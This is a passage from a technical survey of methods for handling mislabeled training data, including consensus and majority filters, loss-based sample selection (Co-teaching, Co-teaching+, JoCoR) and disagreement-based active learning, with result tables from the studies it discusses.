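Real classifiers share many errors, partly because they train on the same data. If all three classifiers in the example made exactly the same errors, each filter would act like a single classifier and remove 400 wrong labels and 1,900 right ones.

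Even a moderate overlap in the classifiers' errors makes a consensus filter remove many more correct labels. If all three classifiers fail on the same tenth of the samples and err independently on the rest, so that each is still 80% accurate, the filter would remove about 960 correct labels instead of 76. It would also remove more wrong labels, about 316 instead of 256, because it would be less common for just one classifier to miss a mistake.

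Brodley and Friedl measured how often their filters discard good samples by changing some labels and checking which samples the filters removed. In one test on land-cover data, they changed about 106 of roughly 3,060 training labels. The nearest-neighbor classifier contradicted 18% of the unchanged labels. Three independent classifiers with that error rate would all contradict about 17 of the unchanged labels, but the consensus filter removed about 174. The number of good samples lost may be smaller, because some of the unchanged labels were probably wrong to begin with.

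### Gains when many labels are wrong

To see whether filtering leads to better models, Brodley and Friedl asked experts which classes people confuse in each of five datasets, such as grassland and wooded grassland. They then randomly swapped labels between those classes in the training data but not in the test data. The table gives test accuracy in percent for one final model per dataset, without added noise and at the 30% setting. At that setting, a sample had a 30% chance of a label change for each class that people confuse with its own, so the share of changed labels ranged from 12% in the fire data to 37% in the road data.

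| Dataset (final model) | No noise: unfiltered | Majority | Consensus | 30% setting: unfiltered | Majority | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land cover (nearest neighbor) | 87.3 | 87.2 | 87.5 | 71.9 | 80.2 | 77.8 |
| Credit approval (linear) | 83.5 | 84.6 | 85.0 | 73.5 | 75.3 | 77.9 |
| Road images (decision tree) | 80.0 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 66.2 | 78.3 | 77.3 |
| Outdoor scenes (nearest neighbor) | 96.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 | 80.3 | 92.7 | 90.2 |
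| Fire severity (decision tree) | 62.0 | 70.6 | 67.8 | 60.8 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

Brodley and Friedl conclude that filtering significantly improves accuracy at noise levels up to 30%. At 30% noise, the gains are large on the road and scene images, but the gain on the credit data could be due to chance. Without added noise, filtering made no clear difference to accuracy on the land-cover and credit data, improved it on the road images, and reduced it somewhat on the scene images, where the labels were probably already good.

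The fire data show how a filter can raise accuracy and still ruin a model. The task was to rate each day from 1 (no fire) to 8 (severe fire). Without added noise, the majority filter cut the training days with a fire from 972 to about 49, but kept 84% of the days without one. The final tree's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 70.6%. Always predicting "no fire" would do about as well, since roughly 70% of days had none. Brodley and Friedl suspect that the weather measurements cannot separate the severity levels, or that the original ratings were too subjective to learn.

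At the 20% setting on the land-cover data, the majority filter kept 18% of the changed labels and removed 20% of the unchanged ones, while the consensus filter kept 42% and removed 7%. The nearest-neighbor model was still more accurate with the majority filter (85.0%) than with the consensus filter (82.8%). Brodley and Friedl conclude from results like this that, in their datasets, keeping a mislabeled sample did more harm than discarding a correctly labeled one. They recommend majority filters when data are plentiful and consensus filters when data are scarce, because losing good samples does more harm in a small dataset.

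However, the added noise was easier to filter than human labeling errors. Within each pair of classes, every sample was equally likely to have its label changed, so most of the changes fell on samples that the classifiers would otherwise classify correctly. Human errors are concentrated on hard inputs, where classifiers have more trouble telling wrong labels from right ones.

### Voting as an alternative to filtering

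A developer who has trained several classifiers for a filter can instead keep all the data and have similar classifiers vote on new inputs. On the land-cover data at the 20% setting, voting was 80.1% accurate, compared with 85.0% for a single nearest-neighbor model trained after majority filtering. On the outdoor scenes at the 5% setting, voting did better, at 96.8% compared with at most 95.7% for a nearest-neighbor model trained on filtered data. Brodley and Friedl argue that voting cannot replace filtering when labels are noisy, and they recommend combining the two.

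Voting did better in later experiments on 54 datasets. A vote among models trained on all the samples clearly beat filtering unless the data were very noisy, and filtering the training data first did not make the vote more accurate. When only one final model was trained on the filtered data, an ensemble was usually a better filter than any single algorithm. These results weaken the case for discarding samples at moderate noise levels if a developer can run several models in production, but some developers can run only one.

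### Dropping ambiguous samples whose labels may be right

Some methods remove samples without assuming that their labels are wrong. An IBM patent by Levanony and Tlusty Shapiro (2023), *Training machine learning models to exclude ambiguous data samples*, describes one for medical images. For some of the training images, an expert's opinion conflicts with the result of a medical examination. In some epochs, the training program drops those conflicting images whose loss exceeds a threshold. It then updates the threshold for the next epoch based on the losses in the remaining training data.

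Suppose a radiologist judges a scan harmless and a later examination finds cancer. The label "cancer" is probably right, but the scan may contain no visible sign of it. Dropping such scans keeps the model from fitting labels that the images do not support. However, it could also remove scans of faint cancers that experts overlook but a model might have learned to recognize. A model could help doctors most in these cases.

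*Filtering Instances and Rejecting Predictions to Obtain Reliable Models in Healthcare* proposes a similar step, which removes hard-to-classify samples before training. The trained model then gives no answer when its confidence is low. Withholding these answers makes it less dangerous to discard hard samples, provided the model is less confident about the kinds of cases that were removed.

### Filtering labels that nobody corrupted on purpose

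Changing labels at random makes it easy to count a filter's mistakes, but it may make the filter look better than it is. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* instead used 19 datasets whose training samples had been labeled by simple rules, such as calling a film review positive if it contained the word "pleasant". Between 3% and 50% of these labels were wrong across the datasets, and the errors depended on the input because each rule fails on particular kinds of text.

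The researchers removed the samples with the lowest trust scores, trained a linear classifier on the rest, and measured its loss on correctly labeled test data. Calibration lowered this loss significantly for all four trust scores.

This is good evidence for calibrating before filtering, but weaker evidence for filtering itself. The significance tests compared calibrated filters with uncalibrated ones, not with training on all the data. The researchers also chose the removal budget using correctly labeled validation samples, which many developers don't have. The smallest budget they tried was 10%, but only 3% of the labels in a dataset of text messages were wrong, so even a perfect filter would have removed at least seven correctly labeled samples for every three mislabeled ones.

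#### Sentence pairs

Sweeney (2021), in *Comparing Methods for Automatic Identification of Mislabeled Data*, tested filters on MNLI, a collection of about 400,000 sentence pairs. Each pair is labeled according to whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Sweeney flagged suspicious pairs with Dataset Cartography, with Cleanlab and with an ensemble of ten linear classifiers. For each method, Sweeney removed the 20,000 to 25,000 flagged pairs and retrained a language model on the rest.

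Sweeney then measured accuracy on HANS, a challenge set of pairs that share many words. A model that relies on shared words will wrongly conclude, for example, that "the pilot called the nurse" follows from "the nurse called the pilot". The table gives the share of such misleading pairs that the retrained model got right and its accuracy on ordinary MNLI test pairs. For comparison, Sweeney also removed the same number of pairs at random.

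| Method | Misleading pairs: flagged removed | Random removed | Ordinary pairs: flagged removed | Random removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset Cartography | 10.8% | 11.0% | 75.3% | 78.3% |
| Cleanlab | 0.0% | 9.2% | 35.4% | 76.0% |
| Ensemble | 9.1% | 10.2% | 75.9% | 74.5% |

A model trained on all of MNLI got 60.8% of the misleading pairs right, and accuracy fell sharply after every removal. It fell almost as far when the removed pairs were random. Losing a random 5% or so of a large dataset should not lower accuracy this much, which suggests that the training runs also differed in some other way. The comparison with random removal is therefore more informative, and Cartography and the ensemble did little better or worse than random removal. The Cleanlab run looks like a training failure, because that model labeled every HANS pair as following, and its 35.4% on ordinary pairs is about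 what a model would get by always giving the same one of three answers.

Sweeney also read 102 flagged pairs per method without seeing their labels. Only 9.8% of the pairs that all ten ensemble classifiers rejected were mislabeled, compared with 88% for Cartography and 55% for Cleanlab. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ensemble, because its pairs came from a group of about 14,000, while the other methods' pairs came from their 500 most suspicious. Still, ten classifiers should do better than that if their errors are even roughly independent. All ten were linear models that used the same language model's numerical representation of the sentences, so they shared its weaknesses. The language model had also been trained on every label in the dataset, including the wrong ones, and may have memorized many of them. Splitting the data for the linear classifiers could not remove the effect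 of that training.

#### Apps that disappear from a store

The largest of these tests had the least encouraging result. Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026), in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, studied 870,514 apps labeled "removed" or "stable" by whether they were still in the store at a later date. Researchers use these labels to predict which apps break the store's rules, but the labels are imperfect because some developers withdraw harmless apps and some spam apps have not been caught yet.

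Dobles Montalvan and colleagues used three methods to flag suspicious apps. The first flagged apps whose features were unusual for their label, the second those whose most similar apps mostly had the other label, and the third those whose label contradicted an out-of-fold prediction by logistic regression, a linear classifier. The researchers then discarded the flagged apps from the training set and measured the final model's AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random app labeled "removed" than to a random app labeled "stable".

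| Apps removed from the training set | Number | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.7908 |
| Apps that all three methods flagged | 5,288 | 0.7899 |
| Apps with unusual features | 30,430 | 0.7882 |
| Apps whose neighbors have the other label | 162,690 | 0.7852 |
| Apps whose label contradicts logistic regression | 185,451 | 0.7681 |
| Apps that at least one method flagged | 275,254 | 0.7690 |

Removing flagged apps never improved on the baseline, and stricter settings of the first two methods did worse. Changing the labels of the apps that all three methods flagged, instead of removing them, made almost no difference. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues ran no significance tests, so the smallest losses may be due to chance. They attribute the larger losses to the removal of difficult cases that a model needs to learn where the classes divide.

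Logistic regression flagged only slightly more apps than the neighbor method but caused four times the loss, so the number of removed apps can't fully explain the difference. A filter with a single classifier removes every sample whose label contradicts that classifier, so all the remaining labels match its predictions. The final model, which was more flexible and built from decision trees, could then learn little more than to imitate logistic regression. A consensus filter avoids this because it keeps any sample whose label matches at least one classifier's prediction.

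The evidence that the flagged labels were wrong is mixed. A model trained only on apps that all three methods flagged had an AUC of 0.25, so it mostly ranked apps backwards. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues see this as a sign of systematic labeling errors. But the methods selected those apps partly because their labels contradicted the usual pattern, so a model trained on them would learn a reversed pattern even if every label were right. A check with two malware scanners is more convincing. Flagged apps were less than half as common among removed apps that the scanners confirmed as malicious under the strictest criterion as among all removed apps. The filters therefore probably found many apps that had left the store for harmless reasons. Discarding them from the training data did not help, though the same kind of errors in the test set may have hidden some of the benefit.

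### Difficult examples of what people prefer

Filtering sometimes helps for reasons unrelated to wrong labels. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* studies preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking which one people prefer. Developers train language models on these pairs to make the preferred answer more likely. The researchers split the pairs into random halves three times and trained a model on each half. The three models that had not trained on a given pair then scored it. The researchers ranked the pairs by average loss and trained the final model on the easier, lower-loss pairs, starting with the easiest.

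The researchers dropped the most difficult half of one widely used dataset. Compared with standard training on all pairs, this raised the final models' win rate by 9–16% on a benchmark that compares their answers with those of a reference model. They had chosen to drop half based on earlier experiments that used the same benchmark's prompts but a different judge, so the gain on new prompts may be somewhat smaller.

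Their explanation is that some pairs are too difficult for the model. In a test of three model sizes from the same family, the best share of the data to train on rose from 64% for the smallest model (3 billion parameters) to 81% for the largest (14 billion). If the difficult pairs were simply mislabeled, larger models should benefit from dropping them too.

Wrong labels may still have contributed to the harm from difficult pairs. Flipping the labels of the most difficult 40% did not help, but flipping reduces the number of wrong labels only if more than half of the flipped labels were wrong. If 30% of those labels had been wrong, flipping them all would have left 70% wrong. That test also used a small, carefully checked dataset, and difficult pairs did more harm on the larger dataset, which is known to contain labeling errors.

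### Missing a wrong label or losing a right one

Developers who prefer aggressive filters assume that leaving in a wrong label does more harm than removing a correct one. Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, criticize existing tools, Cleanlab in particular, for missing too many wrong labels in order to avoid false alarms. Their method, for medical images with two possible classes, fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class using a neural network's internal representations of the images. It flags an image if the other class's distribution fits it better than the recorded class's by more than a chosen factor. In one example, training the network further on corrected labels reduced its test errors by 33.8%.

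This result supports finding more wrong labels, but it does not show that one should discard samples, because Chaudhry and colleagues corrected the labels and kept every image. When a developer changes labels instead of removing samples, a false alarm makes a right label wrong. In the example with 10,000 samples, changing the labels that the majority filter rejects corrects 448 wrong labels but makes 988 right ones wrong, so the number of wrong labels rises from 500 to 1,040. With the consensus filter, it falls to 320.

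In the same example, switching from the consensus filter to the majority filter removes 192 more wrong labels and 912 more right ones. The switch is worthwhile only if keeping a wrong label does more than 912/192 = 4.75 times as much harm as losing a right one. If 20% of the labels were wrong, the majority filter would remove 768 more of each kind, and the switch would be worthwhile if keeping a wrong label did any more harm than losing a right one. This fits the results of Brodley and Friedl, whose majority filters had their clearest advantage when noise was high.

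Discarding correctly labeled samples also does more harm on some tasks than on others. On Google Play, removing many samples made the final model worse, whereas dropping difficult preference pairs improved language models even though many of the labels were probably right. A developer can estimate how many labels are wrong by checking a random sample by hand, but to learn how much each kind of mistake harms the final model, the developer has to train it with and without the filter and compare the results.

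## Training on the samples where two models disagree, or only where they agree

Discarding disputed samples can remove the labels a model can learn the most from. If the models that fit the data so far disagree about an input's class, a correct label shows which of them are wrong, but if they all agree, it only confirms their prediction. Researchers in active learning developed this argument in the early 1990s for tasks where unlabeled inputs are plentiful and labels are expensive.

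### Labels that rule models out

Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and is positive if it exceeds an unknown threshold. If 0.3 is known to be negative and 0.7 positive, any threshold between them fits. Every model that fits classifies 0.1 as negative and 0.9 as positive, so labels for those inputs would rule out no models. The label for 0.5 would rule out half of the remaining range of thresholds.

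*Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) defines the region of uncertainty as all inputs that at least two models classify differently even though both fit every label seen so far. Later work usually calls it the region of disagreement. In the example, it runs from 0.3 to 0.7. If one of the models is perfectly accurate, the others can only be wrong inside the region, so their error is at most the share of inputs that fall there. As the region shrinks, fewer randomly chosen inputs fall inside it, and most new labels add nothing.

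Cohn and colleagues approximated the region with two networks that both fit the labels. They trained one to output positive for as few other inputs as possible and the other for as many as possible. They ignored new inputs on which the networks agreed and requested labels for the rest. When they used this method to predict whether an electric power system was safe from overload, the error with 2,500 labels was 4.21%, compared with 4.82% when they chose all the inputs at random.

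In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) randomly draw a committee of an even number of models from all those that fit the labels so far. They then request the label of an input that half the committee classifies as positive and half as negative. With a very large committee, each label rules out half of the remaining models and so gives one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can give.

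In the threshold example, after ten labels for random inputs, the range of possible thresholds is on average 1/6 wide, and a model picked at random from that range misclassifies about 5.6% of inputs. If each of the ten labels instead halves the range, the width falls to 1/1,024 and the error to about 0.03%. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) show in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* that even with a committee of two, the error falls exponentially with the number of labels, provided the information gained per label stays above some positive minimum.

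The same argument applies when a developer already has the labels and is choosing which samples to discard. Dropping every sample between 0.3 and 0.7 would leave the threshold undetermined within that range, while dropping the samples below 0.3 and above 0.7 would not affect the threshold.

### When the deciding labels may be wrong

Both methods assume that all labels are correct and that some model fits them perfectly. Suppose the true threshold is 0.9 and the first label, for 0.5, is "positive" by mistake. The algorithm rules out thresholds above 0.5 and then requests labels only for smaller numbers. All of those are negative, so it settles on a threshold just below 0.5 and misclassifies 40% of inputs. Later labels can't correct this, because the algorithm never requests labels above 0.5. With 10% random noise, the chance that ten labels are all correct is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

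A more careful algorithm would treat models as less credible when a label contradicts them, but would not rule them out. If a label is wrong with probability ν and the models are evenly split on the sample, the label gives 1 − H(ν) bits of information, where H(ν) = −ν log₂ ν − (1 − ν) log₂(1 − ν). This is 1 bit without noise, 0.53 bits at 10% noise, 0.12 bits at 30% and nothing at 50%. If all the models agree on a sample, its label still does not help to choose between them.

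Random noise therefore makes disputed samples less informative, but only they can show which model is better. The argument for training on them is much weaker if wrong labels are concentrated in the region of disagreement, which tends to happen when people and models find the same inputs hard. With 10% noise overall but 30% in that region, each disputed label gives less than a quarter of the information it would if the noise were spread evenly. If more than half of the labels in some part of the region are wrong, an algorithm that assumes they are mostly right will choose the wrong model.

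### Decoupling: updating only on disagreement

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2017), in *Decoupling "when to update" from "how to update"*, applied the idea to datasets that already have labels, some of them wrong. They were concerned about the late stage of ordinary training. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong at random and a network already predicts the true class for 99% of samples. Its predictions then differ from 10.8% of the recorded labels, and about 92% of those mismatches come from wrong labels. Most of the remaining updates therefore push the network in the wrong direction.

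Their algorithm trains two networks with different random starting weights. For each batch, a small random group of training samples, it does the following:

1. Both networks predict a class for every sample.
2. The algorithm keeps only the samples on which the predictions differ.
3. Both networks update their weights using the recorded labels of those samples.

Random noise stays at 10% among the selected samples, as it does with split votes, so the algorithm keeps the share of wrong labels from rising during training but does not reduce it. The selected samples are also not strictly disputed, because the networks may have trained on them in earlier epochs.

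Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that the algorithm is fast for simple linear classifiers when a perfect classifier exists and the noise is random. Their upper limit on the expected number of updates is proportional to 1/(1 − 2μ)², where μ is the noise rate. Compared with clean labels, 10% noise raises this limit by a factor of about 1.6 and 40% noise by a factor of 25.

The algorithm can train quickly and still give a poor result, because it never corrects an error that both networks share. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz construct a noise-free task on which two randomly initialized classifiers almost always end with at least 12.5% error. They therefore recommend training both networks normally at first, so that the networks share fewer errors when the rule takes effect.

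They tested the method on 13,233 photographs of faces, which an online service had labeled as male or female based on first names. They labeled people with unrecognized names as male. At the end of training, accuracy averaged over the two classes was 88.9% with the ordinary method and 92.2% for one of the two networks trained with the new method. The difference was larger for women, with accuracies of 83.3% and 89.7%. On a cleaner version of the training set, the average accuracies were 92.8% and 93.7%.

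These conditions probably suited the method. The labeling errors came from names, so they depended less on how hard a face was to classify than human errors usually do. The test photographs showed only people whose names the service had matched with full confidence.

### Co-teaching: exchanging samples with small loss

*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) selects samples whose labels seem correct. It also trains two networks. Networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones, so early in training a sample with a small loss is more likely to have a correct label. In each batch, each network trains on the samples that have the smallest losses under the other network.

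The exchange is meant to limit how much each network reinforces its own mistakes. A network that selects its own training samples will keep choosing a mislabeled sample once it has begun to fit the wrong label. Another network with different starting weights may not have fitted that label yet.

In epoch T of Co-teaching, each network keeps the share R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/10, 1) of the batch, where τ is the assumed noise rate. With 45% noise and batches of 128, each network passes on about 99 samples in epoch 5 and about 70 from epoch 10 onward. A sample left out in one epoch can return in a later one, whereas a filter removes samples permanently.

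Han and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100, which is similar but has 100 classes. They added noise to the training labels themselves. Symmetric noise replaces a label with any other class at random, and pair noise always replaces it with the same one other class. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over the last ten epochs. The "one network" column shows a version of MentorNet, an earlier method, in which a single network trains on the samples with the smallest loss.

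| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training | Decoupling | Small loss, one network | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, symmetric 20% | 94.1 | 95.7 | 96.7 | 97.3 |
| MNIST, symmetric 50% | 66.1 | 81.2 | 90.1 | 91.3 |
| MNIST, pair 45% | 56.5 | 58.0 | 80.9 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 76.3 | 80.4 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 48.9 | 51.5 | 71.1 | 74.0 |
| CIFAR-10, pair 45% | 49.5 | 48.8 | 58.1 | 72.6 |
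| CIFAR-100, symmetric 20% | 47.6 | 44.5 | 52.1 | 54.2 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 25.2 | 25.8 | 39.0 | 41.4 |
| CIFAR-100, pair 45% | 32.0 | 26.1 | 31.6 | 34.8 |

With symmetric noise, most of the gain over ordinary training comes from selecting samples with small losses, and the second network adds at most a few points. The exchange matters more with pair noise, where it raises accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.1% to 72.6%. Decoupling helped on MNIST with 50% noise but had little effect or did some harm in most of the harder cases. Han and colleagues found that the samples it selected were no more likely to be correctly labeled than those used in ordinary training.

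Keeping every sample sometimes worked better than leaving some out. One method trains on all the samples and adjusts for the estimated rates at which one class is mislabeled as another. With 20% symmetric noise, it was more accurate than Co-teaching, reaching 84.6% on CIFAR-10 and 61.9% on CIFAR-100. With 45% pair noise, its accuracy fell to 6.6% and 1.6%.

Co-teaching also had the advantage of using the true noise rate. Han and colleagues varied the share of samples dropped on MNIST. With 45% pair noise, accuracy was 67% when the method dropped half as many samples as there were wrong labels, 88% when it dropped equally many, 98% when it dropped a quarter more, and 69% when it dropped half more. Dropping somewhat more samples than there are wrong labels helps because the ranking by loss is imperfect. If the method drops exactly as many, every correct label it drops by mistake leaves a wrong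 one in the training data. MNIST digits are also so similar to each other that a network can lose many correct samples with little loss of accuracy.

### Co-teaching+: small losses within the disagreement

Co-teaching works best while the two networks make different mistakes. In *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2019) found that the networks become more alike during training, so exchanging samples eventually makes little difference. Decoupling keeps the networks different by training them only on samples where their predictions conflict. Co-teaching+ combines the two methods.

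For a batch of B samples, the method first forms the set

D′ = {(xᵢ, yᵢ) : ŷᵢ⁽¹⁾ ≠ ŷᵢ⁽²⁾, i = 1, …, B},

where ŷᵢ⁽¹⁾ and ŷᵢ⁽²⁾ are the classes the networks predict for sample i. From this set, each network selects the share λ(e) with the smallest losses, and the other network trains on them.

With two classes, exactly one network's prediction matches the label of each sample in D′, and that network has the smaller loss on the sample. Each network therefore first selects samples whose labels it predicts correctly and the other network does not. The other network then trains on these samples, whose labels contradict its own predictions but match those of a network that is about as accurate.

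Yu and colleagues use two schedules for the share kept in epoch e. For artificial noise with a known rate τ, they use Co-teaching's schedule, λ(e) = 1 − min{(e/E_k)τ, τ}, with E_k = 10. For noise they treat as realistic, where an estimate of τ may be off, they use

λ(e) = 1 − min{(e/E_k)τ, (1 + (e − E_k)/(E_max − E_k))τ},

with E_max = 200. If τ is 30%, both schedules keep 85% of the conflicting samples in epoch 5 and 70% in epoch 10. The known-rate schedule then stays at 70%, while the other falls to 55% by epoch 105 and 40% by epoch 200. On several datasets, Yu and colleagues also began with ordinary Co-teaching, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 5 on CIFAR-100.

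The Co-teaching+ paper reports that Co-teaching+ was more accurate than Co-teaching on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 20% and 50% symmetric noise and with 45% pair noise. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of 100,000 photographs in 200 classes, average accuracy with 50% symmetric noise was 41.2% for Co-teaching+, 37.1% for Co-teaching, 22.6% for Decoupling and 19.6% for ordinary training. With 45% pair noise, all four methods were between 26% and 28%, and Co-teaching was slightly ahead.

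Yu and colleagues conclude that updating only on samples where the two models disagree "cannot" handle noisy labels. Decoupling's small gains on Tiny-ImageNet support this for hard tasks with heavy noise, but its results on faces and MNIST show that the method sometimes helps.

### JoCoR: pushing the networks to agree

Wei, Feng and colleagues (2020) object in *Combating Noisy Labels by Agreement* that Co-teaching+ discards samples twice, leaving very few when noise is high. At 80% noise, Co-teaching keeps about 26 samples from a batch of 128. If the networks disagree on half of the batch, Co-teaching+ keeps only about 13, some of which may be mislabeled.

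Their method, JoCoR, trains both networks to give similar answers. It computes one joint loss per sample,

ℓ = (1 − λ) · [−log p₁(y) − log p₂(y)] + λ · [KL(p₁‖p₂) + KL(p₂‖p₁)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the networks' probabilities and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. (Here λ is a fixed weight and not the share of samples kept.) The part with weight 1 − λ is small if both networks predict the recorded label, and the part with weight λ is small if they agree with each other. Both networks then train on the samples with the smallest joint loss, using the same schedule as Co-teaching.

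The weight λ strongly affects which samples the method keeps. The table gives the joint loss for three samples in a two-class task.

| Probability of the recorded label (network 1, network 2) | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 0.9, 0.2 | 1.75 | 2.47 |
| 0.1, 0.1 | 4.37 | 0.23 |

With λ = 0.05, the sample whose label both networks contradict has the highest loss. With λ = 0.95, the sample on which the networks disagree has the highest loss, so JoCoR would drop it first and might keep a label that both networks confidently reject. Wei, Feng and colleagues compared four values of λ on MNIST with 50% noise, and 0.95 gave the highest accuracy. At that setting, JoCoR comes close to training only on samples where the networks agree.

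The next table gives their results in percent. "Asymmetric 40%" means that 40% of the labels in half of the classes, or about 20% of all labels, have been replaced with the label of a similar class.

| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training | Decoupling | Co-teaching | Co-teaching+ | JoCoR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, symmetric 20% | 79.6 | 93.2 | 95.1 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| MNIST, symmetric 50% | 52.7 | 69.8 | 89.8 | 95.8 | 96.6 |
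| MNIST, symmetric 80% | 23.4 | 28.5 | 79.7 | 58.9 | 84.9 |
| MNIST, asymmetric 40% | 79.0 | 81.8 | 90.3 | 93.3 | 95.2 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 69.2 | 69.3 | 78.2 | 78.7 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 42.7 | 40.2 | 71.3 | 57.1 | 79.4 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 80% | 16.2 | 15.3 | 26.6 | 24.2 | 27.8 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% | 69.4 | 68.7 | 73.8 | 68.8 | 76.4 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 20% | 35.1 | 33.1 | 43.7 | 49.3 | 53.0 |
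| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 17.0 | 15.3 | 35.0 | 40.0 | 43.5 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 80% | 4.4 | 3.9 | 15.2 | 13.4 | 15.5 |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric 40% | 27.3 | 26.1 | 28.4 | 33.6 | 32.7 |

JoCoR leads in 11 of the 12 rows, though its lead at 80% noise on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is smaller than the variation between runs. Co-teaching+ loses accuracy on MNIST between 50% and 80% noise, which fits the objection that it runs out of usable samples. At 80% noise, the standard deviation of its accuracy across runs was almost 15 points.

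Yu and colleagues found Co-teaching+ better than Co-teaching on CIFAR-10 at 50% noise, but Wei, Feng and colleagues found it 14 points worse. Lu, Bo and He (2021), in *Co-matching*, repeated the comparison with the same kind of network as Wei, Feng and colleagues and got almost the same figures. Yu and colleagues had used a smaller network, which may explain the difference. The benefit of concentrating on disagreement therefore seems to depend on the network and the dataset.

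### Small loss as the common test of a label

Co-teaching+ trains on samples where the networks disagree, and JoCoR pushes the networks to agree, but both use a sample's loss to judge whether its label is right. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) classifies Co-teaching as a method that ranks samples by their most recent loss, unlike scores such as the area under the margin, which average over many epochs. Co-teaching+ applies the same ranking only to samples where the networks disagree, and JoCoR adds a disagreement term to the loss used for ranking. Decoupling, the only one of the four methods that does not use the loss to select samples, was also the weakest in most of these comparisons.

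The results suggest that judging whether labels are correct matters more than choosing between agreement and disagreement. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, Han and colleagues found that selecting samples with small losses raised a single network's accuracy by 22 points, while updating only on disagreements raised it by less than three. Encouraging agreement also helps, since JoCoR was only about as accurate as Co-teaching when Wei, Feng and colleagues removed its push toward agreement but kept the joint selection.

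Clean labels aren't enough for high accuracy, however. On CIFAR-100, Lu and colleagues found that Co-teaching selected a much higher share of correct labels than Co-teaching+ but was less accurate (34.3% versus 39.1% with 50% symmetric noise). They suggest that samples near the boundary between classes, which have relatively high losses, improve a network more than additional samples like those it already classifies well. As in the active-learning argument, this is a weakness of small-loss selection, which favors samples that the network already classifies well. *From Noisy Labels to Intrinsic Structure* (2025) similarly criticizes Co-teaching and JoCoR in medical imaging, where they may drop correctly labeled samples near unclear boundaries.

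### Results as baselines in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use these methods mainly as baselines. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) lists Co-teaching, Co-teaching+ and JoCoR among the "traditional" selection methods. They are sometimes still competitive when noise is moderate. In *Learning from Noisy Labels with Contrastive Co-Transformer* (2025), a newer method performed about as well as Co-teaching and JoCoR on photographs of cars with 20% symmetric noise, but beat JoCoR by 1.3% at 50% noise.

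Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency*, report much larger gaps. On CIFAR-100, their method reached 59.9% with 50% symmetric noise, compared with 43.5% for JoCoR, and 43.5% with 80% noise, compared with 15.5%. Their method also uses the predictions for similar samples to assess a label, and sets a separate threshold for each class. It keeps the samples it identifies as unreliable, but trains on them with new targets derived from a model's predictions.

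Sun and colleagues also compare methods on web-search photographs of aircraft, birds and cars, some of which are mislabelled. Average accuracy over the three sets was 61.9% for ordinary training, 75.6% for Decoupling, 80.4% for Co-teaching, 73.9% for Co-teaching+, 81.5% for JoCoR and 87.1% for the new method. Decoupling did surprisingly well for a method said to be unable to handle noisy labels. Most of the older figures come from earlier papers, so differences in training may account for part of the gaps. On animal photographs, where only about 8% of the labels are wrong, Co-teaching improved on ordinary training by less than a point, from 79.4% to 80.2%, while the new method reached 86.2%.

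Small-loss selection fails when wrong labels are as easy to fit as right ones. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) finds that Co-teaching and DivideMix, a later method that also separates samples by loss, fail in the same high-noise settings for this reason.

Selection also fails when correct labels in some classes have high losses, because choosing the smallest losses from the whole batch can remove entire classes from training. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) tested Co-teaching on skin photographs in which the largest class had about 54 times as many images as the smallest. With 40% asymmetric noise, the trained model recognized no test images from three of the smaller classes. On blood-cell images, where the ratio was about 5 to 1, the same type and level of noise did not cause this failure, and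 accuracy averaged over the classes was 94.1%.

When only one class has noisy labels, the same rule can also drop samples from the other class. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes this problem in astronomy, where a classifier separates real short-lived events in the sky from false ("bogus") detections. Nearly all the label noise is in the bogus class, but Co-teaching may still discard informative examples of real events.

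Developers also rarely know the noise rate, which determines how many samples to drop. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) reports that Co-teaching's fixed schedule worked poorly when the noise rate was unknown. The paper's method instead bases the share dropped from each batch on the number of samples on which the two networks disagree, up to half the batch, and still uses the loss to choose which samples to drop. This makes sense if wrong labels cause most of the disagreement, but if ambiguous or rare samples cause it, the method will discard more correctly labeled samples where the networks are least certain.

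## Fitting every sample and the risk of learning label noise

The selection methods described so far all leave some samples out of training. The opposite policy is interpolation, or fitting every label, right or wrong. Whether this does harm depends on whether fitting a wrong label changes only the model's prediction for that sample or also its predictions for other inputs.

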